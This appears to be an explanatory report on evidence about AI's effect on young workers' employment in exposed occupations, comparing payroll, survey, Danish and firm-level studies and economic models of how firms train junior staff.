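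Remote work can't fully explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks are fairly exposed to AI but have to work in person, and young people's employment in jobs like these also grew more slowly than in less exposed ones. National survey data give the remote-work explanation some support, however. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, but they did find some evidence that it was higher in occupations that offer more remote work.

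The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work pushed firms to write down procedures and assign tasks online, it could have made those tasks easier to hand to software. Dividing the blame between the two would then be somewhat artificial.

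### A market with little hiring or firing

US firms have been hiring and dismissing few people. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2026, argue that this hurts young people most, because they need an employer to hire them for the first time. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also attributes graduates' difficulties to this kind of labor market.

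A general slowdown can create a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations even if it affects both equally. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody. Its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move into them.

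The age at which people join an occupation adds to the effect. Suppose everyone in an exposed occupation joins at 22, after university, and everyone in an unexposed one joins at 18. Each occupation hires 100 people a year and nobody leaves, so each has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. Both then cut hiring to 80 a year for four years. The exposed occupation ends up with 320 workers in that age group, a fall of 20%, while the unexposed one still has 400 because they all joined before the cut. The gap is as large as the one in the payroll data, although both occupations cut hiring equally and AI played no part.

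If a hiring slowdown explained the whole gap, the gap should disappear among jobs that people enter at similar ages. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the second group is small and its numbers are volatile. They also found that firms had cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep the group at its usual size. A hiring slowdown could still account for a substantial part of the gap in graduate jobs, which people tend to enter at about 22.

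*Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, also favors a general explanation. Unemployment had risen over three years for both young graduates and young people without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in exposed occupations. The shared rise points to a common cause, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates, which would appear only as a difference between the two groups' increases.

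AI could also make jobs harder for beginners to get without eliminating them, for example when employers start asking for experience with machine learning. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* finds that the business cycle is the main factor behind young people's recent difficulties in the job market, but that growing demand for AI skills in job adverts explains a meaningful share of them.

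### Education

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026. The researchers use the firms they could follow since 2018 as their main sample, because those data cover the period before the pandemic. Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree weakens the result most.

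| What the estimate controls for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (significant only at the 10% level) | −5.9 (not significant) |
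| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate in the main sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the other. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work makes little further difference.

With all three controls, the estimate is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval in the main sample runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about three, so it includes both no effect and the original estimate of a 17.9-point loss. The interval is wide because education and exposure overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few occupations with similar education and very different exposure to compare.

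Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the smaller estimate may leave out part of AI's effect on employment because it controls for education. They reason that universities mostly teach codified knowledge, which language models reproduce well. To explore this, they had a language model rate 7,514 job titles for how much codified and how much tacit knowledge they require. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second relationship remained significant after controlling for education.

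An alternative explanation is that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic or a slump in graduate recruitment. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell by similar amounts whatever the exposure to AI, as it would in a general slump in graduate hiring. But a slump confined to graduates cannot explain the pattern in occupations with fewer than 30% graduates, where the most exposed occupations lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30.

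The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from about nine to about 18 points. Even nine points would be a substantial loss in three and a half years. But the lower estimate may also include the effects of other causes, so a reader who finds a general slump in graduate hiring more plausible has good reason to think that AI accounts for less than nine points.

### Surveys and government records

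Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, than in ADP's data. In ADP's data, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the disagreement comes from one part of the economy.

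| Difference in growth, most exposed minus least exposed, 2022–2024 | ADP | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

ADP's data and the survey agree closely in the industries where AI might be expected to matter most. They differ in schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing strongly in exposed occupations. Young people who could no longer find office jobs in finance or technology may have taken similar ones in hospitals and public bodies, in which case ADP's sample overstates their losses. Alternatively, the survey may be wrong about this sector. For 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights it gives to respondents. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted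 respondents without weighting them, the difference in this sector shrank by 13 points but stayed positive, and the overall gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points.

Tucker's study avoids survey weights by using administrative records that link employees to employers. It reports employment by industry and state but not by occupation, so a software company's receptionists count as exposed along with its programmers. In the most exposed fifth of these industry–state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline again came from a drop in hiring, and Tucker found the pattern in most sectors of the economy.

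The hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was smaller. An industry that employs 1,000 young workers and hires 300 a year has a hiring rate of 30%. If it loses 12% of its young workers, it employs 880 and needs to hire only 264 a year to reach the same rate. That is enough to replace the workers who leave, but not to bring employment back to 1,000.

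Like the payroll study, Tucker's contains evidence for both sides. When ChatGPT was released, hiring of young people dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. A slow change such as remote work would not produce such a sudden drop. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and, as noted earlier, few firms could have put AI to work so quickly. It would explain the immediate drop if firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest.

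### Figures since the study

In her monthly summaries of the *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July it was 3% lower, the 34th year-on-year fall in a row. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months, so the gap was still widening by three or four percentage points a year.

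Employment in highly exposed jobs has now fallen among people aged 26 to 30 too, and was down 2.1% in July. The small intakes of the past few years are now moving into this age group, since someone who was 23 in early 2023 turned 26 by early 2026. The decline therefore need not mean that AI has started to replace more experienced staff.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the dashboard on 21 October 2026 and reported that the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs had deepened. Its breakdown by sex suggests that the employment gap between the most and least exposed occupations has recently widened more slowly. Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment has fallen by 4.5% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points. Over the past year, it fell by 5.4% in the most exposed and 3.6% in the least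 exposed, a difference of 1.8 points. For young men, the difference narrowed less, from 5.2 points a year to 4.2. Young women's recent losses seem to result more from a weak market for young workers in general than from exposure to AI. The least exposed group is small, however, so its figures may be erratic.

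## Why total employment has held up

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations, it would hardly show in total employment, because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues' growth figures imply that about 57% of these young people worked in the more exposed occupations, which are now short of 21 young workers for every 100 they had. As a share of all jobs in the sample, the shortfall is

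0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

National figures are similar. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers laid off only 1% of their staff in September, and that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest level on record in early November. Hiring was weak, though, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November.

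Employment of older workers in the same occupations kept growing, which the small size of the young group does not explain. Cheaper work can attract more customers, firms that use AI well can grow, and AI creates some new work, all of which can offset the jobs it removes. Many firms also use AI little or not at all.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

Suppose AI lets each person at a bookkeeping firm do 10% more work in the same time. The firm needs about 10% fewer people to serve its existing customers. But if it also cuts its prices by about 10%, it will sell more. How much more depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Together, the two effects give a simple rule:

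change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × productivity gain

| Elasticity | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10% | +5% | −5% |
| 1 | −10% | +10% | 0 |
| 1.5 | −10% | +15% | +5% |

The rule is an approximation for small gains. In the exact version, employment is multiplied by the ratio of new to old productivity raised to the power (elasticity − 1), which gives −4.7% and +4.9% instead of −5% and +5%. The difference matters for very large gains, such as the tenfold one in Amodei's remarks in May. With that gain, employment would fall by 68% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 1.5.

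The rule assumes that labour is the firm's only cost and that all the savings reach customers. If wages are 60% of costs, a 10% productivity gain lowers the price by about 6%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 9% and employment falls by 1%, so the firm needs an elasticity of about 1.7 to keep all its staff. If the firm also keeps half the savings as profit, the price falls by 3%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 sales rise by 4.5% and employment falls by 5.5%. The owners may spend that profit on other things, which creates jobs, though probably not for bookkeepers.

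A single firm usually faces a higher elasticity of demand than its industry, because it can win customers from competitors. If the elasticity is 3 for one bookkeeping firm and 0.5 for bookkeeping as a whole, the first firm to use AI might grow its staff by 20%, largely by taking customers from competitors. Once every firm has made the same productivity gain, the industry employs 5% fewer people. Job growth at firms that adopt AI early is therefore weak evidence about total employment.

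The rule also covers only the number of jobs, not who gets them. A firm that grew from 100 people to 105 could have cut its juniors from 40 to 36 and increased its experienced staff from 60 to 69.

### Work that AI creates

Past automation also created new kinds of jobs, which employed some of the people it displaced. Some of the new work today is checking what AI produces. Lichtenberg reports that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich. The core tasks are the meat, which shrinks, and the supervision and verification around them are the bun, which grows. Firms may therefore need as many people as before, though beginners find supervision and verification the hardest part of the job.

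AI also creates jobs in the construction of data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than in 2022, relative to the trend in other construction. These jobs add to total employment, but they end when the buildings are finished and are of little use to graduates who want to become analysts.

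Some firms may keep people they no longer need. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists eight reasons a middle manager might do this, including wanting people to boss around, wanting someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like a bad person. Hanania offers no data, but his idea fits what firms have done so far, which is to leave vacancies unfilled. This avoids most of the discomfort of dismissing someone. Firms with strong competitors should find it harder to keep surplus staff for long.

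### How much firms and workers use AI

Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reported in December 2026 show that 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In mid-2025, the overall share was about 9%, but much of the apparent jump comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function.

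Other surveys show much higher AI use. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a survey of executives in which about 78% of US firms used AI in late 2025. It also cites a Census supplement from about the same time in which 18% of firms used AI, and those firms had 32% of all employees. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at those firms.

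Employees of such firms do not necessarily use AI much. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Workers also use AI for only some of their tasks. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude covered only 33%.

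Partial adoption reduces any effect on total employment. If firms employing 32% of workers needed 5% fewer people, and no other firm hired more, total employment would fall by 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a percent a year, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a slightly weaker economy.

### Studies of the whole US workforce

Since 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University has used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to track whether AI is affecting employment. Its researchers first looked at the mix of occupations, because they expected any important restructuring to change how many people do each job, and found nothing unusual. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the 2026 results show little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn allowed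 for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found no relationship.

These results cover total employment, where a 0.9% loss confined to young workers would be very hard to see. The choice of exposure score also matters. Gimbel and colleagues compared seven scores and found that computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another.

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, used five measures of exposure to AI to look for harm to employment. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers did not leave the labour force more often than before, and did not move to less exposed occupations. Industries with the most exposed workers kept growing.

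Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at industries because a firm can cut jobs that are not exposed to AI. In their example, a firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones, and AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm gives the skilled worker some of the other workers' tasks and dismisses one of those workers. In a comparison of occupations, the exposed worker would have kept their job and an unexposed worker would have lost theirs. This is similar to a senior employee using AI to do without a junior, except that many juniors are in exposed occupations too.

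Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that unemployment rose among both young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their occupations were exposed. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so, like the data on benefit claims, it misses those who have never had a job. Two of the five measures of exposure did show a relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers of all ages, of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. One of the two is based on the same GPT-4 ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, so the studies may disagree partly because they measure exposure differently.

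In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the same survey but measured exposure by people's actual use of Claude, giving more weight to uses that automate tasks. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks rarely appear in the usage logs. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

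The study could detect a difference of about one percentage point. That is enough to detect a white-collar recession that doubled exposed workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%, but probably not the losses among the young. The missing young workers equal about 1.3% of all staff in the more exposed occupations, as calculated at the start of this section. The study would detect their absence only if most of them were unemployed and had last worked in such an occupation, but many have presumably found other work or gone back to university.

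Massenkoff and McCrory also measured hiring directly by counting the people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The rate at which they entered highly exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones, was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall among older workers. The result is only just statistically significant, and survey respondents often misreport job changes. Still, the study found a sign of the same hiring slowdown that appears in the payroll data, even though it found no effect on unemployment. It comes from Anthropic, which sells AI but has publicly warned of job losses, so the company's interest could bias the study in either direction.

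Johnston and Makridis (2026) used US data up to 2024 and found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker's Census Bureau study split workers by age and found that employment of the youngest fell in the most exposed industries. Both findings can be right, because a sector can add experienced workers faster than it loses beginners.

### Denmark

Danish records offer a more direct test because they link employers' approaches to AI with what happens to their workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, uses surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. The study's finding of no effect on pay or hours, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not.

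The 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), finds that the work itself changed a good deal. Most employers in the exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives, workers reported being more productive, and some had new tasks connected to AI. The evidence on job changes is also consistent with AI helping some workers move into better-paying occupations. Two years after firms began to adopt chatbots, none of this had affected workers' earnings.

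According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern of falling employment among young workers in Denmark as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged AI use. If AI caused the fall, one would expect it to be larger at those firms, so this is some of the best evidence that something else caused at least part of it.

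This evidence is not conclusive, because whether an employer encourages chatbot use is a loose measure of adoption. Employees use chatbots with or without encouragement, which makes the firms that encourage it more like those that don't. An employer that never encouraged its staff to use AI can also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them. And the surveys cover chatbots that people consulted, not agents that did the work.

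### Growth at firms that adopt AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses résumés and job adverts from 2010 to 2023, so it covers older kinds of AI and the first year of ChatGPT. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms, it uses the universities each firm had traditionally hired from, which affected how easily the firm could recruit people with AI skills. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks rose. But firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people in all occupations, so the effect on total employment was small.

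Research has also found that demand for workers holds up better when AI exposure is concentrated in a few of a job's tasks. If AI can do five of ten tasks completely, the worker can spend the time saved on the other five. If it can do half of every task, the worker has no unexposed tasks to move to. A junior job that consists mostly of exposed tasks leaves the worker few others to take up.

Kharazian and colleagues measure AI adoption by what firms spend on it. Their spending data are payments to AI vendors by customers of Ramp, which processes card and bill payments for businesses. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, which benefits when its customers spend more, on AI or anything else. The third works at Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce records. The data cover 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026, and a firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100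 a month on AI for three months in a row.

Over the two years after adopting AI, firms in the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee averaged 10.2% more staff than similar firms that adopted later. They had 12.0% more entry-level staff but 6.7% more staff in management and other senior posts, so the senior share of their workforce fell. Total staff did not change at the other two-thirds of adopters, but the entry-level share fell by about half a percentage point and the senior share rose by about 0.7 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger found shifts in the same direction.

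| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in total staff | None detectable | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level staff | None detectable | +12.0% |

The heavy spenders are mostly small, so they employed only about 5% of the adopters' staff. The average heavy spender had ten entry-level staff, so a 12% increase adds little more than one person. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters averaged 546 employees and lost about 20 juniors each. The two studies define junior staff in the same way and use the same supplier's records, so their results probably conflict mostly because they looked at very different firms. Start-ups may typically add a junior while large companies stop replacing theirs.

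It is also doubtful that AI spending caused the heavy spenders' growth. About a third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money can use it to buy AI tools and hire people in the same month. Comparing heavy spenders with firms that adopted later removes lasting differences between adopters and other firms, but not the effect of a funding round. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed significantly from the comparison group's. The growth was statistically significant in only one sector, information, which includes software and media firms.

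Headcounts leave out workers who are not employees. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stevens, one of those colleagues, which found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers later cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. For every dollar they cut from freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. A firm can therefore replace freelancers with AI while its own staff grows.

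### What these studies could have detected

Only some of the studies could have detected job losses confined to young workers, and only some cover a period when firms were using agents.

| Study | Latest data | Could it show losses among the young? | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | 2026 | Not in total employment | Partly |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Early 2025 | Partly, but not for people who never had a job | No |
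| Massenkoff and McCrory | Around the start of 2026 | Yes, and hiring was slightly down | Barely |
| Johnston and Makridis | 2024 | No, sector totals only | No |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Surveys up to 2024 | Yes, but losses did not depend on employers' policy | No |
| Hampole and colleagues | 2023 | No, occupations only | No |
| Kharazian and colleagues | February 2026 | Partly, by job level but not by age | Partly |

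No study that could have detected job losses among young workers contradicts the fall in their employment, although the Danish study casts doubt on whether AI caused it. The only studies that clearly extend into the period when AI agents have been in use are the Yale series and that of Kharazian and colleagues, whose data come mostly from before it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that even sound findings about current models could soon be out of date.

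### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Counts of layoffs are more up to date. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month in total.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, also counts the job cuts that employers announce. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, according to a Chinese financial news report on the firm's figures (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). This was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, even though cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

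The monthly count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely because a few large announcements dominate it. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Consumer goods makers and insurers accounted for more of the November cuts than of earlier ones, and technology companies for less. A month's count can include jobs that will exist for years, because some announcements are long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

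Such counts can be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has also described cases in which companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, but AI does not do the work of the people dismissed. A technology company that cuts staff to pay for data centres, for example, has cut them because of AI without automating their jobs.

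The layoff counts can also be far too low because they leave out posts that firms never fill, and most of the junior jobs seem to have disappeared that way. Goldman's model, which tries to include such losses, put the net reduction in June at about 11,000 jobs a month, about twice its count of layoffs. At that rate, the reduction over a year would be about 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of US payroll employment. Goldman also found that payrolls grew more slowly in service industries that use more AI. This conflicts with Johnston and Makridis's result, perhaps because Goldman's data run two years later.

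### Whether a recession would change the picture

Goldman's economists expect AI's effect on employment to grow once the economy weakens. In October 2026, Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the whole transition. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards, rather than declining steadily as computers and machines improved. A firm with growing sales can keep staff it no longer needs, as Hanania suggests, but one that is losing money has to choose whom to keep.

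If this is right, employment has held up partly because there has been no recession since ChatGPT's release, and studies of these years cannot show how firms would behave in one. The pattern comes from only four recessions and involved different jobs from those AI now affects. A recession would also reduce junior hiring whether or not firms used AI, so researchers would have to check whether firms afterwards refilled junior posts in exposed occupations as quickly as in others. Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027.

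## How skills are passed on when juniors do less of the work

A firm that leaves a junior post unfilled also loses the experienced employee the junior might have become ten years later. Whether firms keep training beginners depends largely on who pays for the training. Until now, juniors have mostly paid for it themselves by doing routine work for less than it is worth.

### The training bargain

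The economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of training. *Specific training* is useful only at the firm that provides it, like learning its in-house booking system. *General training*, like learning to read a balance sheet, is useful to any employer. A firm can recover the cost of specific training because employees cannot use the skill elsewhere. But if it pays for general training, a competitor can hire the trained person away with a higher salary, without having paid for the training. Firms therefore provide too little general training unless workers pay for it in some way.

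New graduates rarely have the money to pay for their own training, and they find it hard to borrow. Luis Garicano, who developed the theory of knowledge hierarchies, told Epoch AI that lenders struggle to secure a loan against a skill because people cannot pledge themselves as collateral. If an investor instead bought a share of a graduate's future earnings, the graduate would have less reason to work hard.

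So juniors work in exchange for training. *The AI Becker problem*, by Garicano in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. At 2,000 hours a year, the associate brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, several times a first-year salary. Some juniors also work very long hours. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) notes that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week and under-report them to get round an 80-hour limit. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019), the employer's best contract combines the two, with the apprentice working inefficiently hard for little or no pay.

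The employer also has a reason to teach slowly, because a junior who is taught everything at the start can leave straight away. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) works out the most profitable pace. The firm first teaches the junior, for free, enough to produce about 37% of a fully trained person's output (1/e, where e ≈ 2.72). The junior then earns the remaining knowledge by working.

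A simple version of the model shows where e comes from. Let a fully trained person produce one unit a year, let r be the interest rate and let training last T years. A junior who stays earns nothing during training and one unit a year afterwards. A junior who leaves after t years, able to produce x a year, earns x from then on. Staying is worth at least as much as leaving only if the firm has taught no more than

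x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

The junior's output therefore grows at the rate r, which is also the rate at which future income loses value. Each year of training is worth the same to the firm today, and its total profit is

T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of low-paid work, but the junior has to start at a lower level of output. The firm's profit is highest when training lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual interest rate, and the junior then starts at 1/e (about 37%) of full output. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years, which is longer than the junior needs to learn the job.

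### When AI can do the routine work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how AI affects the training of juniors. AI does all the work below an *automation threshold*, so it can do everything that a junior who knows less than that can do. AI may also make fully trained people more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between the rising threshold, which shrinks the firm's profit from training, and the rising productivity of trained workers, which increases it.

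They measure the distance between the two with the *expertise leverage ratio*:

ratio = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e, a novice who can just beat the AI produces less than 37% of full output. The firm would have started its juniors at 37% anyway, so training takes as long as before and is at least as profitable. If the ratio is below e, a junior who starts at 37% is no better than the AI, so the firm has to teach more for free at the start and has less knowledge left to exchange for the junior's work.

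If the ratio is 4, the novice who can just beat the AI produces 25% of full output, and nothing changes. If the ratio is 2, that novice produces 50%, so juniors have to start at that level. The table shows the firm's profit, measured in years of a trained person's output, under the simple version of the model with an interest rate of 10%.

| Ratio | Output needed to beat the AI | Junior's starting output | Years of training | Firm's profit |
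|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 67% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 91% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

At a ratio of 2, the firm's profit falls by only 6%, so a ratio below e does not end training by itself. In slides for a 2025 talk, *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano adds that training is most likely to collapse where taking on a junior is expensive. If recruiting and settling in a junior costs the firm three years of an expert's output, the firm still makes a profit at a ratio of 2, but at 1.5 it loses money and stops hiring. A firm could therefore go on hiring juniors for years while AI improves, and then stop quite suddenly.

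Training can be at least as profitable as it was before AI even if the ratio is low. If AI doubles what a trained person produces and the ratio is 1.5, the firm's profit is 2 × 2.7, or 5.4 years of an expert's pre-AI output, compared with 3.7 before. Training is sure to remain worthwhile if the ratio is above e, but below e it depends on figures like these.

Nobody seems to have measured the ratio in a real profession. Garicano told Epoch AI that the paper was purely theoretical and invited others to estimate it, and the interviewer worried that any estimate would go out of date as fast as the AI models. The theory assumes that AI takes over work in the order in which people learn it. Garicano acknowledges that AI often does hard things well and then makes silly mistakes, but argues that people still have to know more than the AI to correct it, because if anyone could spot the mistakes, beginners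 would be useful from their first day.

### Which experts juniors learn from

Garicano and Rayo consider one expert and one novice. Ide looks at a whole economy, where automation also affects which experts novices work with.

In Ide's model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. An expert's project consists of N units of routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Novices pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside the expert and become exactly as skilled. Each expert needs more than one novice, so there are not enough novices for everyone, and only the best experts get any. Each generation therefore learns from the better part of the previous one, and in the long run output grows every period by the factor

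(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger the further the best experts are ahead of the rest.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts train 1.7 novices each. If machines take over another half unit of tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, so the novices spread over the best 83 experts. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from worse experts.

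The table shows what happens to output if a period lasts ten years, as the discount rate in Ide's example suggests. Output before the change is set to 100.

| Years after the change | Without more automation | With more automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 10 | 130 | 184 |
| 20 | 170 | 202 |
| 30 | 222 | 221 |
| 40 | 289 | 242 |

Output jumps by 68% at first, because in this example machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts can now run projects. But annual growth slows from 2.7% to 0.9%, and after 30 years the economy is no richer than it would have been without the machines. Total future output, discounted at 4% a year, is more than a sixth lower. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, since they assume that machines take over 29% of novices' work at once. If machines took over 3%, annual growth would be about 0.15 percentage points lower.

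In this model, the best experts automate too much because their novices already work for free and cannot offer more. The novices would pay for their positions, but they have no money and cannot borrow. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores most of what the position was worth to the novice.

The result reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the falls in junior hiring fit displacement better, but acknowledges that nobody has tracked where the affected juniors went. Press reports suggest that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that first jobs matter. Ide cites Oyer, who found that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting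 effects on their research.

Ide differs from Garicano and Rayo on why automating routine work could be a problem. In an extension of Ide's model, automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm learning, but in Garicano and Rayo's model even an intern's photocopying helps pay for the training, so an intern whose photocopying is automated can lose the job.

### Why firms may not solve this themselves

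Suppose ten similar firms can each train one junior at a net cost of $50,000, and a trained worker then brings in $100,000 more than their pay for whichever firm employs them. If trained workers move freely between firms, a firm that trains someone spends $50,000 for a one-in-ten chance of $100,000. If all ten firms train a junior, each gains $50,000 on average. But each would gain more by leaving the training to the other nine, and if they all reason this way, none of them trains anyone.

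Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model a similar problem across the whole economy. In the model, workers learn faster the more tasks people still do, and become managers once they know enough. Managers create new tasks using the same technology that automates existing ones. Workers can use their skills at other firms, and each firm is too small for its decisions to change how fast the industry's workers learn. A junior cannot solve the problem by accepting lower pay, because one person's offer will not persuade a firm to reverse an automation decision that affects many jobs.

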